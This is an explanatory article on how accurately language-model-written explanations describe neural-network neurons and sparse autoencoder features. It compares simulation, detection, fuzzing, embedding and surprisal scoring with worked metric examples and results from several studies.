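# How accurate are the explanations that language models write for the features of neural networks?

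## What a feature explanation claims, and what would make it accurate

A feature explanation is a short text, often a single sentence, that describes what one small part of a neural network responds to. A typical example is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge." Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, need these explanations because the numbers inside a network are otherwise unlabelled. Since 2023 they have mostly used language models to write the explanations and to check them. To judge how accurate an explanation is, we first need to know what it claims.

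### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and then predicts the next token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over its own combination of neurons.

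The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of separate parts. For a list of activations x, the SAE finds

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as x. Each f(x) is a single number, zero or positive, that measures how much of that direction is present on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum and also large values of f, so that only a few terms are above zero on any token. Each f is a new unit that, with luck, has one meaning where the neurons had several. A neuron and an SAE unit both produce one number per token, so the same methods of explanation apply to both, and the word "feature" can refer to either.

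SAEs can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest of the three. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

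### Collect, explain, score

Nobody can read through that many features. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and spending one minute on each would take a person more than 5,000 hours. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), studies that rely on human inspection typically cover around a hundred features. So in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write explanations and to test them. OpenAI released the explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most later work follows the same three steps.

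Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens. Even with that much text, about 15% of the features in a layer never fired in an SAE with 131,000 features built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

Next, a language model called the explainer is given some of the passages on which the feature fired and writes a sentence about what they share. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens for each feature, marking the tokens on which the feature fired and listing underneath how strongly it fired on each. For one feature, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described what they shared as prepositions and verbs of directional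 movement, often a return or reversal.

A second language model, the scorer, then gets the explanation and a set of other passages, and predicts from the explanation alone where the feature fires in them. The explanation's score is how accurate those predictions are.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same general procedure with some added safeguards. The passages used to write explanations and those used to test them come from separate sets of articles, so an explanation can't score well merely because it fits the passages it was based on. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions and test the other's. The test set for a feature contains up to 50 passages on which it fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't, plus up to 50 harder negatives, on which it doesn't fire but a similar feature does.

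The whole business is cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at $200.

### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation works as a rule that matches some passages and not others, so it can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Paulo and several of his co-authors work, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it comes after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, since it also matches "bus stop", while "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, since it leaves out "won't stop". The example derives from a real neuron noticed by Leo Gao, one of the researchers on the OpenAI project. That neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well.

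To measure the difference, suppose there are 10,000 passages. The feature fires on 100 of them, 60 containing "don't stop" and 40 containing "won't stop". The word "stop" appears in another 400 passages where the feature does not fire.

| | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation matches, feature fires | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Explanation matches, feature silent | 400 | 0 | 0 |
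| No match, feature fires | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| No match, feature silent | 9,500 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of matching passages where the feature fires, 100 out of 500 for the broad explanation. Recall is the share of passages where the feature fires that the explanation matches, 60 out of 100 for the narrow one. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low.

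Plain accuracy, the share of all passages sorted correctly, is nearly useless for a feature that fires this rarely, because an explanation that matched nothing would be right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of firing passages sorted correctly and the share of silent passages sorted correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for scorers that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen firing passage gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a scorer that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

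The last two rows of the table rank the flawed explanations differently. F1 is much lower for the broad explanation. Balanced accuracy is almost perfect for it, because its 400 wrong matches are a small share of the 9,900 passages where the feature is silent. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested for this weakness. They took the correct concept for a neuron, added random false matches until it covered twice as many inputs, and checked whether each metric fell. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell for about 54% of neurons and AUROC for about 59%, while F1 fell for more than 99%. The failures came from neurons that fire rarely. SAE features also fire very rarely, since Paulo and colleagues put the firing passages at under 0.01% of the relevant text for each feature.

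Precision, however, depends on the mix of passages in the test. If a test draws 100 firing passages and 100 silent ones at random from the invented 10,000, only about four of the silent ones will contain "stop", so the broad explanation gets a precision of about 0.96 instead of 0.20. A precision figure means little unless we know what proportion of the passages were silent and whether any of the silent ones were near misses.

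### Firing on, firing only on, and causing

An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" is a noun phrase, so it doesn't specify exactly what it claims about the feature. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the claim exact by treating the explanation as the set of strings it describes. They count it as true if the feature fires on every string in the set and on no others, two conditions that need different evidence.

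One claim is that the feature fires on the things the explanation describes. To test this, a researcher collects text that fits the explanation and checks whether the feature fires on it. If "2001" fits the explanation but the feature doesn't fire on it, that failure lowers the explanation's precision.

The other claim is that the feature fires on nothing else. To test it, the researcher looks at the places where the feature fires and checks whether each one fits the explanation. Firing on "pizza" counts against the claim, and such failures lower recall. The claim is usually false for polysemantic neurons. "Korean text" might have high precision as an explanation of the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model, but it leaves out the citations, dialogue and HTTP requests that also activate the neuron.

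It is easy to collect evidence for only one of these and think it supports both. Perhaps the most common check in the older literature was to show people the passages or images with the highest activations and ask whether the explanation fitted them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures only recall. Even if all of those passages mention "stop", they don't show whether "stop" also occurs where the feature is inactive.

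Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for how reliably the described thing is present when the feature fires, which is recall in the terms above, and "sensitivity" for how reliably the feature fires when the thing is present, which is precision. One of their features fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The explanation "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of 0.81. The share of active tokens that are Arabic ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so the explanation describes strong firing well and weak firing poorly. Whether to call it accurate depends partly on how much the weak firing matters. Bricken and colleagues argue that weak firing matters less than strong firing, because larger activations have larger effects on the output.

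The remaining claim is about what the feature causes, which does not follow from when it fires. OpenAI gave an example in its 2023 announcement. A neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" is true in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which effect the neuron has.

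Templeton and colleagues tested separately when a feature for errors in code fires and what effect it has on the model's output. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. To test its effect, they forced the feature to three times its maximum value while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. The explanation was accurate for both firing and effect, but a feature's effect can be easier to explain than its firing. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, yet has no simple description in terms of the text that makes it fire. Firing and effect also differ in aggregate results. In *From Input to Output* (2026), explanations of SAE features matched firing best at the earliest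 layer, scoring 0.960 on both measures of that match, but the rating for how clearly a feature's firing and its effect fit together was higher at layer 24, at 4.28 against 3.94.

Most automatic scores test only the claims about firing. A high score does not support conclusions about what a feature does inside the model, though those conclusions may be correct.

### No answer key

An explanation such as "Arabic script" can be checked with a short program, because the script occupies known blocks of character codes. Explanations of the neurons in an image classifier's final layer can also be checked, because the classifier's designers chose the category each neuron stands for. Most features cannot be checked in these ways. Templeton and colleagues note that the character-based method does not carry over to more abstract features, and that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires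 on text that fits its explanation. That measurement requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is hard to get. The feature may also stand for something more specific than the researchers realised, in which case it will not fire on some text that seems to fit.

Most features have no ground-truth explanation with which to compare the one that the explainer wrote. The wording of an explanation can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 before they could mark anything right or wrong, and remarked that explanations often need explanations of their own. Some features may not have a good explanation at all. Kim and colleagues distinguish cases where the explainer overlooks a pattern, such as a shared topic or word ending, from cases where the feature fires on text with no pattern. A researcher can't tell from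 a low score alone which has happened.

Every score therefore measures an explanation's accuracy only indirectly. The simulation score uses a scorer's guesses at the activation on each token. The detection and fuzzing scores use the scorer's ability to pick out the passages or tokens on which the feature fires, and the intervention score uses the change in the model's output when researchers alter the feature. Kim and colleagues point out that different scores can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and that different explainers often produce contradictory explanations of the same feature. They run three explainers and three metrics, put more trust in the results on which these agree, and have a person look at the doubtful cases. They concede that explainers may agree because they share a bias.

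## Simulation scoring: predicting activations token by token

Bills and colleagues developed simulation scoring for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Detection and fuzzing came later, as cheaper alternatives.

### From passages to predictions

Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activations. To explain a neuron, they used the twenty excerpts on which it fired most strongly. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), class notes on their paper, they did this because random excerpts led to worse explanations. GPT-4 received excerpts as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fired on.

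A separate call to GPT-4, which Bills and colleagues called the simulator, then served as the scorer. It predicted the activation on each token of a passage as a whole number from 0 to 10. The final prediction for each token was the average of the eleven possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the simulator gave each one. If the simulator puts a probability of 0.7 on 0, 0.2 on 5 and 0.1 on 10, the final prediction is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

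Calling the simulating model once per token would be slow, so Bills and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists every token in the passage with "unknown" in place of its activation. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of the possible activation values at each "unknown". The prediction for a token depends only on the text up to that token. This suits GPT-2 XL, whose neurons can't respond to later text either.

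### Computing the score

Random passages alone make a poor test because most features rarely fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random passages of 64 tokens have about a 6% chance of containing a token on which it fires. If it fires on none, the real activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

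Bills and colleagues therefore reported a "top-and-random" score, based on the five passages on which each neuron fires most strongly and five random passages. They included the random ones to catch explanations that are too broad, since an explanation that matches almost anything will lead the simulator to predict firing in them too.

The score is the Pearson correlation between real and predicted activations, computed once over all the tokens of the ten passages together. With a for the real activation on a token, p for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens, the formula is

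r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them. Suppose the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and 0. The averages are 2.67 and 1.67. The top of the fraction is 53.3 and the two sums under the square root are 93.3 and 51.3, so r = 53.3 ÷ √(93.3 × 51.3) ≈ 0.77.

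| Predictions | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 | none | 0.77 |
| 0, 0, 4, 0, 1, 0 | every prediction halved | 0.77 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | false alarm on the fifth token removed | 0.83 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 6 | firing on the sixth token predicted | 0.97 |

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so halving all of a simulator's predictions doesn't change its score. Missing a strong activation lowers the score much more than wrongly predicting a weak one.

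Pooling the tokens also gives a simulator some credit for predicting higher values in the passages where the neuron fires than in the random ones, even if it picks the wrong tokens within them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's released data. GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160, while a rule that ignored the explanations and predicted firing throughout the first five passages listed, which are the top-activating ones, averaged 0.227.

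### What OpenAI found in 2023

Most of the explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the research organisation Transluce. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the real activations. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the 307,200, with a score of at least 0.8, which accounts for at least 64% of the variation. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons.

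OpenAI also reported that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Larger explainer models did better, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Larger simulators also did better, but not as well as people who did the same prediction task. Scores dropped sharply as the model under study got bigger, and were lower in later layers.

Revising the explanations raised the scores. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the researchers checked how the neuron responded to them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation to fit the results. This helps with a weakness of the basic method, which gives the explainer only passages where the neuron fires strongly and so little evidence about where it doesn't.

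Bills and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to tell whether the low scores came from the explainer or from the neurons. They explained directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The same explainer and simulator could therefore score well on some parts of the network, so the neurons' polysemanticity was probably a large part of the problem. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure selected them for the same score that it then reported.

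GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to predict activations, so an explanation might have scored well but made little sense to a person. Bills and colleagues checked for this by showing explanations to people, who tended to prefer the ones with higher scores.

### Ablation scoring

Correlation treats every token alike, but an error in a neuron's activation matters more if it changes what the model goes on to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL processed a text, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from normal. For comparison, they replaced the real activations with the neuron's average activation and measured the same thing. The score is

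1 − (change with simulated activations) ÷ (change with the average activation)

where each change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens. If the simulated values shift the output by 0.02 and the average activation shifts it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1. Predictions that are no better than the average activation score 0, and worse ones score below 0.

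Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the paper's gold standard, but it took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) supports this for image models. Across several ways of explaining the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation. Halving the correlation therefore cuts the ablation score to about a quarter, so explanations with modest correlations have ablation scores near zero. None of the existing methods averaged above 0.02 on the layer studied, and the best new one reached 0.0727. According to the same paper, most of Bills and colleagues' explanations also scored very close to 0 on random text.

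Ablation scoring still tests a claim about when the neuron fires, even though it changes the neuron's activation. The model's output only determines how much each wrong prediction counts.

### How a bad explanation gets a high score

Huang and colleagues showed that an explanation can be wrong about half of what it covers and still get a perfect simulation score. For example, if a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the explanation's precision is 0.5 on a test set with an equal number of passages containing each year.

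The simulation score will probably miss this. The five top-activating passages all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts firing there. The mistake can only lower the score if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If q is the share of passages in the corpus that contain it, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

With q at 0.1%, the probability that at least one of the five random passages contains "2001" is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a simulator that follows the explanation exactly gets a score of 1. An even chance of including "2001" would take 693 random passages. The calculation leaves out the top-activating passages, where "2001" may be more common than in ordinary text because nearby years often appear together.

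The penalty is also small when "2001" appears. Suppose each of the top passages contains "2000" once, the neuron's activation is 10 each time, and the simulator predicts 10 for both years and 0 for everything else. One "2001" among the random passages would lower the score from 1 to about 0.91, still well above the 0.8 that OpenAI used to identify well-explained neurons.

Random passages reveal some explanations that are too broad. If an explanation wrongly included a word that appears in half of all passages, that word would have a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of the five random passages. But random passages rarely reveal that an explanation is slightly too broad, because the text it wrongly includes is usually uncommon. This is why EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall. Huang and colleagues measured precision directly on explanations that had scored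 at least 0.8, and it averaged 0.64.

For the same reason, the score can miss a second meaning. If the neuron also fired moderately on "pizza", the five strongest passages might all still be about the year 2000, and leaving "pizza" out of the explanation would affect the score only if the word appeared in one of the randomly chosen passages.

### Transluce's trained explainer and simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce wanted to make simulation scoring efficient enough to use many times on each neuron, and found the 2023 method too slow. A simulator that works from a prompt alone has to be a large model, and the list of tokens and placeholders makes the prompt long. The method also requires the simulator's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10, which ruled out most commercial models.

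Choi and colleagues replaced the earlier simulator with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which they trained to predict the activation on each token from an explanation and the plain text. In the first round, they trained it on explanations picked at random from those the explainer had written. They then used the resulting simulator to find the best explanation of each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those explanations.

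They also marked the strongly activating tokens in the running text when generating explanations, instead of listing every token with its activation, which led to higher scores. They then had the explainer write many candidates for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, four of five candidates, including "mentions of stability, reliability" and "specific terms related to technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates, but by less each time.

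Choi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the winning explanations for 2,000 neurons so that it would write better candidates. They then used it to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 25 candidates each for the neuron's positive and negative activations. Writing the explanations cost about $15,950 and simulation about $5,170, which together come to 4.6 cents per neuron. They later trained an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B and released it, along with the simulator, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

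Choi and colleagues found that their automated explanations scored higher than a human expert's on 100 neurons, the reverse of the 2023 result, in which people wrote better explanations than the model. On passages not used to choose the explanations, the automated ones averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The expert could see the simulation score and revise, and tried about three explanations per neuron, while the automated explainer had 25 attempts. Part of its lead may therefore come from having more chances to find an explanation that the simulator scored highly.

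Choi and colleagues also scored both sets with an untrained simulator, Llama 3.1 70B working from a prompt in the 2023 style. The automated explanations still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The explanations were the same in both tests, so changing the simulator lowered the automated explanations' average by more than a third. The rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how much the explanations improved, especially as the two studies also used different models and text.

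Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training the simulator may teach it links between the wording of explanations and activations that a person wouldn't recognise, so it may give high scores to explanations that are less useful to people. The new method also has the same gap that Huang and colleagues pointed out. Transluce scored each explanation on 20 top-activating passages and only five random ones, so the chance of catching "2001" is still about 0.5%. After trying the explanations in a tool for inspecting and steering the model, Choi and colleagues concluded that applications need more precise explanations and a score based on precision.

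### Simulation scoring since then

Simulation scoring remains in use in 2026. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into several explanations, scores them by the correlation between simulated and real activations. Transluce has released another trained simulator, for features inside Llama 3.1 8B, which works the same way as the first.

Scores still vary with the simulator. Chen kept the original passages and GPT-4 explanations for the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and changed only the simulator. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4, 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the 2023 prompt, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

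Studies that use the same name for the procedure can also carry it out differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has Google's Gemini Flash write its predictions as a list of numbers from 0 to 10, which avoids the need for probabilities. The paper describes these as predictions for individual tokens, but its prompt has the model predict how strongly the feature would activate on each of several "pieces of text". If those pieces are whole passages, the score doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the right token, and shouldn't be compared with scores from 2023.

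Researchers who work with millions of SAE features have turned to other scores mainly because simulation is expensive. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each, compared with $1,300 for its own pipeline using Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues found that simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing, and about thirty times as much if the simulator predicts one token at a time. At those prices, researchers can afford to test each explanation on only a few passages, so the test is even less likely to include the rare text where an explanation that is slightly too broad is wrong.

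## Detection and fuzzing: sorting text by whether the feature fires

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer answers yes or no instead of predicting values from 0 to 10 as in simulation scoring. It judges a whole passage in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing. Because an SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that separates text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't.

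### Why a yes or no might be enough

They argue that a very crude predictor would account for most of the variation in a feature's activations. It predicts zero where it expects the feature not to fire, and the feature's average firing strength everywhere else.

A little algebra shows when this holds. Suppose a feature fires on a share p of tokens, and its activation on those tokens has mean m and standard deviation s. The total variance of its activation is

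p·s² + p(1 − p)·m²

and the crude predictor, if it is always right about when the feature fires, accounts for the second term. When p is tiny, that term's share of the total is close to

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

With a mean of 10, the share is 80% if the standard deviation is 5 and 50% if it is 10. So even for a rarely firing feature, the yes-or-no answer is sufficient only if the firing strengths cluster around their mean. Otherwise the test loses information, because it counts both barely active and strongly active tokens as "yes".

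### Preparing the passages

Paulo and colleagues took their ten million tokens, in stretches of 256, from RedPajama-v2, a public dataset for training language models. The choice of text affects whether they can explain a feature at all. In the SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in a layer fired at most 200 times, including the 15% that never fired. On the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%.

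Showing the explainer ten passages per feature instead of forty lowered the typical detection score from 0.74 to 0.71, and showing it sixty gave no improvement over forty. The passages are only 32 tokens long, so a feature that depends on something said a page earlier will seem to have no pattern. Paulo and colleagues expected to miss such features and left them for later work.

Each explanation was tested on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. The firing passages were ranked by how strongly the feature fires and divided into ten equal groups, and ten passages were taken from each, so the weakest tenth counts as much as the strongest. Explanations written only from the passages with the strongest firing do worse on the groups with weak firing.

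### Detection

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, with nothing marked. It returns a list of five digits, 1 for each passage it predicts contains the feature and 0 for the others. The score is the share of passages it sorts correctly.

In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The first passage mentions the tight end Rob Gronkowski, the second is about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, the third mentions a defensive end, the fourth is about which videos can carry advertisements, and the fifth names a tackle and a guard. The model answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which counts the tackle and the guard as matches but not the defensive end, although all three are football positions. The instructions also tell the scorer to return 1 if a sentence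 is "correctly labeled", which makes sense for fuzzing but not for passages without labels. Flaws like these could lower an explanation's score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

For the 131,000-feature SAE, the median detection score was 0.74, and half of the explanations scored between 0.63 and 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer an explanation for a different feature, the median was 0.51, about chance. A larger SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.83. Explanations of neurons scored much lower, with a median of 0.59 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparse by counting only the 32 most active on each token.

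A score of 0.74 means that the scorer sorted 148 of the 200 passages correctly. Recognising 96 of the firing passages and 52 of the silent ones would suggest that the explanation is too broad, while 52 firing and 96 silent would suggest that it is too narrow. Both cases give the same score, so telling them apart requires the separate counts, which the test also collects.

The score also depends on which model does the scoring, though less than simulation scores do. With the same explanations, the median score was 0.74 with Llama 70B, 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.70 with Llama 8B.

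### Fuzzing

Detection doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the right token. An explanation such as "articles about football" could score well on a feature that fires only on the names of positions, because the two usually occur in the same passages. Fuzzing checks the tokens by giving the scorer the explanation and five passages with some tokens between markers, then asking whether the markers are in the right places.

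In the football example, a passage with markers around "tight end" is correctly marked. A passage that says offensive line coaches are "large, demanding men" is incorrectly marked, with markers around "about" and "men". A passage about a defensive end is also incorrectly marked, because every marked token has to fit the explanation and the markers are around "to the" as well as "defensive".

In the first version of the method, in July 2024, EleutherAI built these items for each feature from 70 passages on which the feature fires, seven from each tenth of the range of strengths. In 50 of them it marked the tokens on which the feature fires. In the other 20 it marked randomly chosen tokens on which the feature does not fire, matching the average number of marked tokens per passage. A scorer that approved every passage would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy,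 which gives that scorer 0.5.

EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though random markings should be easy to reject, and suggested that the task might be too hard. The results in the 2025 paper are better. The median fuzzing score for the 131,000-feature SAE was 0.76. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong items, a scorer with that score must have rejected at least 52% of the wrong ones, but it could have accepted the rest. A scorer may also recognise a wrong item from the way the researchers made it, without using the explanation.

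### Embedding and surprisal scoring, and what each test costs

Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't ask a language model for an answer at all.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The similarity between the explanation and a passage serves as the confidence that the feature fires there, and the score is the AUROC of these confidences. A model with 7 billion parameters didn't give noticeably better results.

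Surprisal scoring relies on a language model's ability to predict text. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make the firing passages easier to predict. For each passage x, the researchers compute

log p(x | explanation) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

where the second term uses a fixed, uninformative description in place of the explanation. If the log probability of a passage is −60 after the real explanation and −66 after the uninformative one, its value is 6. The score is again the AUROC, which here measures how often a firing passage has a higher value than a silent one.

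Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing each explanation on 100 passages:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | 100,000 features with Llama 70B | 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass per passage | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
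| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Most of the input for detection and fuzzing is the same instructions and worked examples, resent with every five passages, so a provider that stores repeated text could charge less. Embedding scoring uses about 4,000 tokens per feature and a much cheaper model, so scoring 100,000 features costs about $50.

Even the cheaper tests cost far more than writing the explanations. At $588 per 100,000 features, testing a million features by detection would cost about $5,900, roughly thirty times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues give for writing a million explanations.

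### Where the scores agree and disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured how similarly the scores ranked the explanations using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Simulation | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
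| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Simulation | | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing both test whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, and they agree well. Detection, embedding and surprisal scoring test whether it identifies the right passages, and they also agree fairly well. Agreement between the two groups is weaker, except that fuzzing and detection correlate at 0.73. Simulation and detection correlate at 0.44, so an explanation near the top of one ranking can easily be in the middle of the other.

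One feature in layer 8 has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Its explanation describes verbs that "link a subject to additional information", usually in formal or descriptive writing. In the sentence "For instance, this is technically correct syntax", the feature fires on "is". With markers around "is", the scorer correctly judged that the feature fires there. Without the markers, it wrongly predicted that the feature doesn't fire in the sentence. It also wrongly predicted that the feature fires in a sentence about preventing "larger issues down the road", which also has a linking verb.

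The explanation gives the right kind of token but not the context in which the feature fires on it. Verbs such as "is" appear in a large share of English passages, so knowing that the feature fires on some of them is little help in picking out the passages where it fires. Fuzzing, at least as EleutherAI first built it, can't reveal this problem, because the feature fires on every passage in the test and the scorer only has to judge whether the right tokens are marked. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using the two scores together. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that an explanation has left out the context.

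Fuzzing can also overstate how well an explanation predicts where a feature fires. Another feature in the same layer has the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", followed by a remark about requests for specific data on a web page. The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A web address contains many tokens, and the feature fires on only some of them. The simulator had to predict which ones, while the fuzzing scorer mostly had to tell marked links from other marked words, which is much easier.

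Embedding scores go wrong in a different way. A feature that fires on "plus" in phrases such as "plus installation and construction costs" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything and so don't resemble the explanation in meaning. A feature explained as verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement scored 0.74 on embedding, since most of the firing passages do mention movement, but only 0.04 on simulation, because the simulator predicted firing on the wrong words within them.

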